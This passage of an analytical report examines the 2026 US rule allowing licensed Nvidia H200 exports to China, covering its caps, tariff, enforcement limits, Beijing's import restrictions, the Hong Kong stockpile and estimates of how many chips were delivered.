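| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | no | no |

The H100 could qualify for an export licence under the new policy without incurring the 25 per cent tariff, because its memory is too slow for the tariff to apply.

The rule joins the ceilings with "and", so a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its bandwidth is below 6,500. The B30A fails because it meets only the bandwidth ceiling. Some accounts describe the ceilings as alternatives, including McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, which uses "or". Under that reading, the B30A would qualify.

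BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the agency published the rule. The binding paragraphs do not include this cutoff, but they require the exporter to report how many units it has shipped to American customers.

The presumption of denial remains for:

- chips above either ceiling
- applications without the required certifications, or at least a commitment to file them before export
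- chips sent to China from any country other than the United States
- transfers from one company to another within China
- data centres outside China that belong to Chinese companies

McGuire argued that the restriction on overseas data centres has the benefit of stopping Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but the drawback that all the exported chips will be used inside China.

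### The 50 per cent cap

The exporter must show that its sales of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States. BIS measures both in TPP:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The American total covers shipments from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. The exporter must do the calculation separately for each model. Since every H200 has the same TPP, the cap allows one H200 for China for every two shipped to American customers. McGuire counted chips instead of TPP and got the same ratio. He cited estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China, and thought the rule might allow another 1 million H100s.

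It is less clear whether the cap covers all licences together. Covington describes it as a limit on the chips exported under "the license", which would let each licence allow the full amount. But BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau", which suggests a single total. McGuire also read the rule that way.

The cap counts all past sales, so when American customers move on to newer chips, it stops growing but does not shrink. The table starts from McGuire's 2 million H200s and assumes that American sales fade out over three years. For comparison, the last column shows a cap based only on each year's American sales.

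| Year | H200s sold in the US that year | US total since launch | Total allowed for China under the rule | Allowed that year under an annual cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200,000 | 2,200,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2027 | 50,000 | 2,250,000 | 1,125,000 | 25,000 |
| 2028 | 0 | 2,250,000 | 1,125,000 | 0 |

Under the actual rule, Nvidia could sell China more than a million H200s in 2028 if it had not used up its allowance, even after American customers had stopped buying them. An annual cap would have ended sales to China by then. Once Nvidia had used up the allowance, it would have to sell two more H200s in the United States for each additional one it sent to China, which it might do by cutting the American price.

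The cap also rules out chips made only for China, because it limits a chip's sales there to half its American sales. Nvidia therefore could not use the new policy to sell another chip like the H800.

McGuire saw a greater danger that the government might later apply the same formula to Blackwell. He estimated that this could allow exports to China of 2.5 million GB300s, which contain Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, in 2027.

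### Protecting American supply

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, beyond normal waiting times. Nvidia therefore could not send H200s to China if that would hold up Blackwell deliveries in the United States. The exporter must certify too that the Chinese orders will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

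McGuire doubted that Nvidia could credibly promise this, because high-bandwidth memory and other parts were in short supply worldwide. The capacity promise covers only chip factories, and different companies make the memory. But Nvidia would still break its promise on delays if a memory shortage held up an American order.

This condition could therefore be stricter than the cap. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, almost any new H200 production for China competes with something an American customer wants. Selling China finished chips from a warehouse is easier to justify, if no American customer wants them.

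### From Taiwan to a Chinese data centre

Suppose that Alibaba orders an H200.

1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence that names Alibaba. It files the certifications or commits to filing them before export.
2. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip. Nvidia can't ship it straight to China, because BIS presumes denial for exports from abroad, so it sends the chip to the United States.
3. The importer pays the 25 per cent tariff. On a declared value of $27,000, the middle of the price range given earlier, this comes to $6,750.
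4. An American laboratory tests a sample of chips from the shipment, which it selects itself. It confirms that their speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth do not exceed the figures in the application. Nvidia sends BIS the laboratory's certificate.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to China, if the Chinese authorities let it in. It does not get the tariff back. The United States often refunds duties on goods that companies import and then re-export, but Trump's proclamation rules this out.
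6. Alibaba may use the chip or rent out its computing power. It would need another American licence to pass the chip to a different Chinese company.

In December, a White House official told Reuters that US officials would conduct a "security review" of the chips. Under the final rule, the chips instead go to a private laboratory, which checks only that they match their specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial stake in the sale, and not be controlled by a Chinese company.

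The proclamation exempts chips for large American data centres from the tariff. It also exempts chips for repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector, if they are used in the United States. It defines a data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so some smaller operators might have to rely on another exemption.

The tariff also applies to products that contain the chip. An H200 server with eight chips costs about ten times as much as one chip, or $270,000 at the price above. The tariff on the server would be $67,500, compared with $54,000 if Nvidia imported the eight chips separately.

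An importer might try to avoid the tariff by having the chips tested in a foreign trade zone, where companies can hold goods without paying duty until the goods formally enter the country. The BIS rule appears to prevent this by requiring testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which generally excludes these zones under US customs law.

### Why a tariff, and whether it is legal

A tariff avoids the most obvious legal problems of the earlier 15 per cent arrangement, which looked like a licence fee or an export tax. Customs officers, rather than BIS, collect it when the chip enters the country. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Reason (2026) called the tariff an apparent "constitutional workaround".

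*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) concluded that the rule and the tariff together amount to a 25 per cent export fee. Only chips for China have to pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review. A Singaporean company can have its H200s shipped directly from Taiwan without paying the tariff, and exemptions cover nearly all the chips that enter the United States and stay there. A court that looked at the practical effect could therefore treat the tariff as a tax on exports. The government could reply that the duty is due on entry, whether or not the chip leaves.

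Trump's Section 232 proclamation says that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but an H200 on its way to Alibaba does not increase that dependence, because it enters the country only for testing that BIS requires. The government's best answer is that the tariff gives Nvidia some reason to move production to the United States. The tariff applies only to imports, so Nvidia could sell US-made H200s to China without paying the 25 per cent.

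The ban on licence fees also still applies, according to an article in Lawfare. The government can say that BIS charges nothing for the licence itself, but the testing requirement in effect makes paying the tariff a condition of getting one.

In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026) the day before BIS issued the rule, House members warned that the government's 25% share of sales would give it a reason to approve more chips than was good for national security. A million H200s at $27,000 each would bring the government $6.75 billion.

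### Customer screening and remote users

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no company on the main US blacklists is involved in the sale. Military users and blacklisted companies may not use the chips remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and physically protects the chips. The exporter must also list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

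Companies that rent out computing power face further limits. They and their customers may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of such a model, as several Chinese developers routinely do. The companies also may not give military users access to the models, even indirectly, which they could hardly prevent if anyone could download the weights.

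The rule does not automatically exclude companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. McGuire noted that Tencent was on that list, and the Pentagon added Alibaba in June 2026, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. By May, the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Tencent and Alibaba.

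### What BIS can check inside China

BIS can check some conditions from within the United States. Nvidia's records show how many H200s it has sold domestically, and the laboratory's certificate shows whether the chips match the application. The conditions on customers are much harder to check because the evidence is in China and mostly comes from the buyer.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that it is nearly impossible to verify who is using the chips, and for what, once they reach China. A buyer can move them or give others remote access without the exporter's knowledge. The brief added that knowing the user would not be enough, because outsiders cannot monitor what the chips are computing. It also pointed to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Such tools let the military benefit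 from a civilian company's chips without using the chips itself.

McGuire argued that the rule could not be both effective and permissive. If BIS demanded convincing evidence for every certification, it would have to block most or all sales. If it accepted the exporter's word, the conditions would achieve little, because BIS could rarely prove that a certification was knowingly false.

The administration defended the approval mainly by pointing to its conditions. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. In February Lutnick told a hearing that the licence terms were very detailed and that Nvidia "must live with" them. But when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect limits on the chips' use, he deferred to Trump,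 BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. Nvidia had reportedly not yet accepted the proposed terms, including the customer screening.

Kessler was more specific in July, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS had screened the buyers and refused some orders, and that buyers had to accept inspections. FDD noted that he did not say whether any inspections had taken place. The Commerce Department also gave Congress a list of H200 applications and their status, but AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that the list was confidential.

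Inspections would address part of the criticism. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and see whether any are missing, which should deter resale. Detecting a forbidden remote user is harder, because it requires honest records from the buyer. The Chinese government can also refuse to let inspectors into the building.

BIS has few people for this work. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Kessler (2026) said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad to cover every kind of controlled export worldwide. He asked for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

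Republican support for the policy depended partly on enforcement. At a House hearing in January, Representative Bill Huizenga said he appreciated the rule but that rules are "only as good as your willingness to enforce them", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Three people later told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Their account weakens the administration's claim that careful review would make up for what it could not verify in China, though it does not prove that BIS skipped any checks.

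In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The requirement should be easier to enforce in countries such as Malaysia, where many data centre operators rely on American suppliers and US officials are more likely to get local cooperation.

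## 2026: how many H200s reached China

Nvidia had probably delivered between 30,000 and 100,000 H200s to mainland China under US licences by 17 November 2026, when it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The US government had licensed many more, up to 100,000 each for some companies. As with the H20, Beijing was the main obstacle. It let small batches into the mainland and told companies to keep the rest in Hong Kong. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were there, several times as many as Nvidia's reported sales can explain.

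### Licences without deliveries, January to July

The new BIS rule took effect on 15 January, but both governments held up sales. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's study of the Chinese debate for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the US State Department pushed in early February for tighter terms and a security review before customers got licences.

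The two authors also report that China authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s in early 2026. This is hard to reconcile with reports from January that Beijing would approve imports only in special cases. The conditions may explain the discrepancy, as Chinese officials were considering making companies buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order. The three companies had not turned their approvals into purchases.

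By May the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including those three and the online retailer JD.com, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July the department approved a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other companies to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, AsiaOne reported. Li (2026) noted in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries remained negligible as the number of licensed buyers grew.

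BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed at a House hearing on 14 July that shipments had begun, but only in very small numbers (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so any large licensed stock in Hong Kong must have arrived later.

Nvidia's results set an upper limit on these early deliveries. In the quarter to 26 July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data centre revenue (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). That is less than $890 million, or at most 37,000 chips at $24,000 each, the low end of the price range given earlier. The real number was probably far smaller, unless Nvidia shipped most of the chips in the twelve days after Kessler spoke.

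### Beijing's import permission

A US licence lets Nvidia export an H200, but the buyer also needs Chinese permission to bring it into mainland China, so either government can stop a sale that the other has approved. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes the two permissions as separate systems. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

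Beijing loosened its position slightly in July. The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, half the number that Beijing had reportedly authorised for three companies at the start of the year. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which would reserve the imports for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind the H200.

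Even then, Beijing did not want most of the licensed chips on the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, explains that the aim was to support Chinese chipmakers. Regulators told companies they could send H200s to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border.

The US rules left Chinese companies few places outside the mainland to put H200s. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it, but BIS applies a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. A company that wanted to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments therefore could not simply send its H200s to Malaysia.

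Most of the H200s in Hong Kong are probably in storage, because the city is a poor place to run so many chips. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that the city cannot power them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to about 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

### Buying for speed or abstaining for independence

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether China should buy the H200, according to Wang and Delach's review of state media and writing by people close to policymakers. Supporters of buying it argued that China has plenty of engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power, which slows training and limits how widely companies can offer their models. The Securities Times, a state-run financial newspaper, reported that the H100 and H200 were still preferred for heavy training.

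Those who wanted to abstain worried most about dependence. Some companies had built their AI systems around the H20 and then lost their supply without warning in April 2025. In December 2025 the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening US rules could not restore trust, because buyers would still fear another interruption.

This argument is stronger against relying on future deliveries than against buying chips once, because the H20s that companies already owned kept working after the ban. A company risks little by buying 10,000 H200s beyond what its plans require, but it could be left with an empty data centre if it designs one around a promised 100,000 that never arrive.

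Commentators also feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just as they needed sales and experience of how their chips perform in real data centres. Some worried that developers would depend more on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, instead of moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. But many developers already use CUDA on older Nvidia chips, so a few tens of thousands of H200s would probably make little difference.

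Commentators also raised a security objection, extending Beijing's 2025 suspicions about the H20 to the H200. Those suspicions would be a good reason to keep the chips out of government systems, but a weaker reason to stop ByteDance from training a commercial model on them.

Wang and Delach found that the most authoritative commentary leaned towards independence, which China was supporting with chip subsidies of up to $70 billion. Companies wanted both H200s and Chinese chips. Alibaba, for example, was seeking H200s while launching its own chip for training and inference, the Zhenwu 810E. From July, Beijing's policy gave companies a few H200s for the work that most needed them and kept most of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

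### The August deliveries and Nvidia's revenue

On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. A few other companies were expecting similar shipments.

One source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November. With that many chips, the 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier would take about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so they are more useful for smaller models and experiments.

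In August NVIDIA told investors to assume no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the following quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of "licensed" Hopper data centre products to China in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 40 times what it earned from the H20 under the August 2025 licences, but about 2 per cent of its reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

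Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold or at what price. The table uses the earlier range of $24,000 to $30,000, inferred from the Institute for Progress's figures, and two higher prices. The first is the top of the range plus the full 25 per cent tariff, assuming Nvidia added it to the price. The second is roughly what a reseller charged in October, when a Chinese university's purchasing notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or a little over $60,000.

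| Price per H200 | H200s sold for $2.4 billion | Value of 600,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 100,000 | $14.4 billion |
| $25,000 | 96,000 | $15.0 billion |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | $16.2 billion |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | $18.0 billion |
| $37,500 (tariff added) | 64,000 | $22.5 billion |
| $60,000 (resale) | 40,000 | $36.0 billion |

The best estimate is 80,000 to 100,000 H200s. Nvidia could charge somewhat more because H200s were scarce on the mainland, but a resale price includes the reseller's profit and the value of having a chip already in the country. The estimate also assumes that all the revenue came from H200s. Nvidia could also sell the H20 and H100, which belong to the same Hopper family, under licence, but there is no sign that it sold many of either that quarter.

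### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $24,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would be worth 6 to 7.5 times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter.

Sales in other quarters cannot make up the difference. Sales before 26 July totaled less than $890 million. Nvidia left licensed Hoppers out of its forecast for the quarter that began on 26 October, which it could hardly have done if it had just sold more than $10 billion worth.

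The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and some later production could bring that to 600,000. Companies normally record revenue when the buyer takes control, so chips that Nvidia still owned would not appear in its sales even if they were already in Hong Kong. The US licences probably allowed for that many, since ten buyers could each take up to 100,000, or a million in total.

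The non-refundable 25 per cent tariff is a problem for this explanation. For 600,000 chips it would come to $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and Nvidia would have taken a large risk by paying this on chips that Beijing might never admit. It might have accepted that risk if Chinese customers had paid deposits, which would also not count as revenue until Nvidia completed the sale.

Alternatively, the sources might have counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese customers but was still keeping in Taiwan or elsewhere. This would fit the August report and avoid the tariff problem. The speed of the build-up is another reason to treat the figure with caution. In mid-July Kessler had described shipments to Hong Kong and the mainland as trivial, so about 37,000 chips a week would have had to arrive over the next 16 weeks. Nvidia could supply that many from existing stock, but each shipment also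 had to go through American customs and laboratory testing.

Two other explanations seem weaker:

- Nvidia may have sold chips to server makers outside China and recorded the revenue under another country. But these chips would still have needed licences for China, and Nvidia had little reason to leave them out when it told investors about its licensed sales there.
- Some of the chips may have come through unlicensed channels. But 600,000 is more than four times the estimated number of AI chips that smugglers brought into China in all of 2024.

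Neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government responded to Reuters' request for comment. Nvidia's inventory and customer deposits would show whether it still owned the chips, and US customs receipts would show whether they had passed through the United States. BIS has the licence records, but the list it gave Congress is confidential.

### Chips outside the licences

Three of Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had also reached the mainland outside licensed sales, through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October a seller there was asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The price suggests that neither licensed nor unlicensed supply was close to meeting demand.

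Northwestern Polytechnical University, which listed the two H200 cards, is on a US trade blacklist, according to EconoTimes. The January rule bars blacklisted organisations from taking part in licensed sales. The notice did not confirm delivery or give the cards' source, but if they arrived, they probably came through an unlicensed channel or from a buyer who broke the licence terms.

A larger Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI*, 2026). The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. This total cannot be converted into a number of H200s because it covers several kinds of chip, includes buildings and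 power systems, and counts planned as well as finished projects.

Chinese companies also turned to weaker Nvidia products that comply with US rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. The orders may not all become sales, because Beijing had stopped purchases of a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, the year before.

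### Best estimates for the mainland and Hong Kong

| Location | Licensed H200s, mid-November 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 30,000–100,000, most likely about 50,000 | Batches of about 10,000 for several companies; Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales |
| Hong Kong | 20,000–600,000 | Sold chips that did not reach the mainland; Reuters' report of the stockpile |

The low figure for the mainland assumes only three companies received 10,000 chips each. The high figure assumes every H200 Nvidia sold in the quarter to October reached the mainland, which is unlikely because Beijing had told companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. If "several" companies means four to six, the total is 40,000 to 60,000. Some of the most recent arrivals may not have been running yet. Smuggled H200s would add to these numbers, but no reliable count of them exists.

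An H200 has the same calculating speed as an H100, so these deliveries equal 30,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The H20s delivered before the April 2025 ban provided about 207,000.

The low estimate for Hong Kong, 20,000 chips, assumes that Nvidia sold 80,000 and that 60,000 of them reached the mainland. The high estimate is the full stockpile that Reuters reported. Several hundred thousand seems more likely than 20,000, because the August report about Nvidia's stock suggests that the chips exist, even if some are elsewhere. But almost none of this stock should count as computing power that Chinese companies can use.

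### The halt in November

Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say when shipments had stopped, why, or whether they might resume. Her statement that they had stopped was new. Leaving China out of the forecast would have meant little on its own, because Nvidia had done the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there.

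Beijing's restrictions are the simplest explanation, because Nvidia had little reason to send more H200s to Hong Kong if hundreds of thousands were already waiting for import approval. But those restrictions were months old, and Huang, the company's main advocate for selling to China, had just left. On the day of Kress's statement, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

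The US government had also issued its new rule on remote access the day before. That rule is unlikely to be the direct cause, because H200s for China already needed licences, but it may have made Nvidia more cautious about the Chinese market in general.

Nvidia had not announced a resumption by early December. The chips in Hong Kong could still reach the mainland despite the halt. If Chinese companies already own them, Beijing could let them in without Nvidia shipping any more. Releasing 600,000 would give the mainland at least six times as many licensed H200s as it has now. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it would first have to complete the sales, or it could try to sell them elsewhere.

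## Estimates of what H200 sales would add in 2026, checked against deliveries

Between December 2025 and March 2026, analysts published estimates implying that China could receive between about 800,000 and 5 million H200s. By mid-November 2026, about 50,000 had probably reached the mainland under licence. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but most of the estimates assumed that Beijing would allow the imports.

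### China's chips before the H200

The difference H200s could make depends on how much computing power China already had. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts, working separately, both estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

Aqib Zakaria added up chips by source, comparing them by 8-bit speed:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
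| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, which have the computing power of 224,000 H100s. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese companies.

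Without the rented chips, the stock inside China was about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This objection seems weak because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre. But the US government can restrict rentals more easily than it can take back chips already in China.

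The figure for chips inside China fits two other estimates. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Zakaria's unit counts add up to about 4.8 million, so the average chip in China has less than 40 per cent of an H100's speed. A reader of his article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

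Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started from the work that China's chips do. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. For training, he took the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half in case of under-reporting, and extrapolated to other developers. His total was 298 million H100-hours a year, which would need 128,000 chips if they trained for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation. He then made two adjustments for idle chips:

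Inference chips, 55 per cent in use: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000

All chips, 20 per cent in use: (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The match with Zakaria's total is weaker evidence than it looks. In the last step, Corvino divides 559,000 chips by 20 per cent, his estimate of the share of all China's chips working at a given moment. He considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 559,000 already include inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. On his figures, only about 271,000 are working at an average moment, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing that number by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, half his estimate. Zakaria's count is therefore the better guide.

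### The uncertainty about smuggling

Zakaria's figure for smuggled chips may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumed a higher number of smuggled chips than Zakaria did, and assumed that more of them were Blackwells.

Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts with chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, left legitimate supply chains. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported tens of thousands more chips than reporters could trace to its data centres. Epoch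 AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, using journalists' interviews with dealers. It gave a median of 700,000.

Both methods depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Its estimate is also not fully independent of Zakaria's, because both drew on the same earlier study of smuggling in 2024.

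Using Epoch AI's median instead of Zakaria's raises the estimated stock in China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100-equivalents. This difference is four times the likely H200 deliveries. Epoch AI's full range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the US rules would have let Nvidia sell.

### The Institute for Progress's nine scenarios

The Institute for Progress estimated how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026 if the US government allowed unlimited H200 sales. It reused most of the assumptions from its B30A report, including American output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents. The nine scenarios again differ in how much China buys or smuggles and whether chipmakers can expand production.

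In its H200 analysis, IFP compared chips by 8-bit speed instead of TPP, which raises its estimate of Chinese output from 167,000 to about 250,000 B300-equivalents. On this measure, the US advantage without exports or smuggling is 21 to 1. It rises to 49 to 1 if developers make full use of 4-bit calculation, which would triple the speed of about 70 per cent of US output but would not speed up Chinese chips.

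IFP assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on B30As, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, but get only 70 per cent as much computing power for the money. It also assumed that smuggling would continue. In the most cautious sales scenario, China spends enough to buy 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output of 4.34 million B300-equivalents. Smuggling at the rate in the B30A report adds 276,000. At 8 bits, this gives:

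H200 purchases: 4.34 million × 0.26 × 0.7 = 790,000 B300-equivalents

US advantage: 6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ (250,000 + 276,000 + 790,000) = 3.9

IFP's own result is 4.0. The same calculation at 4 bits gives 6.6, close to its 6.7.

IFP's report gives ranges of 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1 and describes both as assuming 4-bit use, but these calculations indicate that the first must be the 8-bit range. The lowest ratio is 1.3 in the body of the report and 1.2 in the summary, and IFP's stated assumptions are not precise enough to determine which is right. With either figure, the United States would keep only a narrow lead in the most extreme scenario.

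IFP counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision. The cautious scenario therefore implies sales of about 2 million H200s, and the most extreme one roughly 5 million. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s because Beijing had restricted the H20 but not the H200, which had no Chinese competitor.

### Estimates based on the 50 per cent cap

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, calculated how many chips the January rule's cap would allow. It estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide, 85 per cent of them in the United States:

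2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000, for a total of 890,000. If officials also licensed the H100 and every other chip the rule made eligible, the total would be 2.3 million.

The 85 per cent is approximate because CNAS derived it from the location of AI supercomputers in early 2025, not from H200 sales. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) assumed 75 per cent and got about 817,000 for the two chips. IFP thought the true limit could be as high as 1 million.

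The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) used the 890,000 figure to estimate that H200 sales at the cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year, which would make the increase about 230 per cent.

Deliveries may fall far below a cap. CNAS recognised this, noting that Chinese customs had reportedly told agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. IAPS was more confident, expecting sales of hundreds of thousands of chips and taking Nvidia's production plans as a sign that the company could easily reach the cap.

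### The three-million-chip case

Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, considered what would happen if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. He presented this volume as plausible because it would be only about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, whereas China had provided 20 to 25 per cent of the company's revenue before the controls.

The figure is only 9 per cent because an H200 has much less computing power than a Blackwell or Rubin. By number of chips, 3 million is 44 per cent of the 6.75 million that McGuire expected Nvidia to make, and about three times what the BIS cap allows.

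McGuire calculated that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data centre with 750,000 H200s, nearly three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus at the time. ByteDance had received about 10,000 by August.

He also thought Beijing's refusal to admit the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. But Beijing kept most H200s out too, so protecting Chinese chipmakers now looks like the better explanation.

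### Why the estimates were too high

Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The multiples in the table use 50,000 as the number delivered to the mainland.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Multiple of deliveries | Beijing's permission | US licensing | Nvidia's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, largest sales scenario | about 5 million | 100 | failed | failed | failed |
| McGuire | 3 million | 60 | failed | failed | failed |
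| CNAS, all newly eligible chips | 2.3 million | 46 | failed | failed | doubtful |
| IFP, most cautious sales scenario | 2 million | 40 | failed | failed | doubtful |
| CNAS and IAPS, cap | 890,000 | 18 | failed | held | held |
| IFP, cap | 817,000–1 million | 16–20 | failed | held | held |

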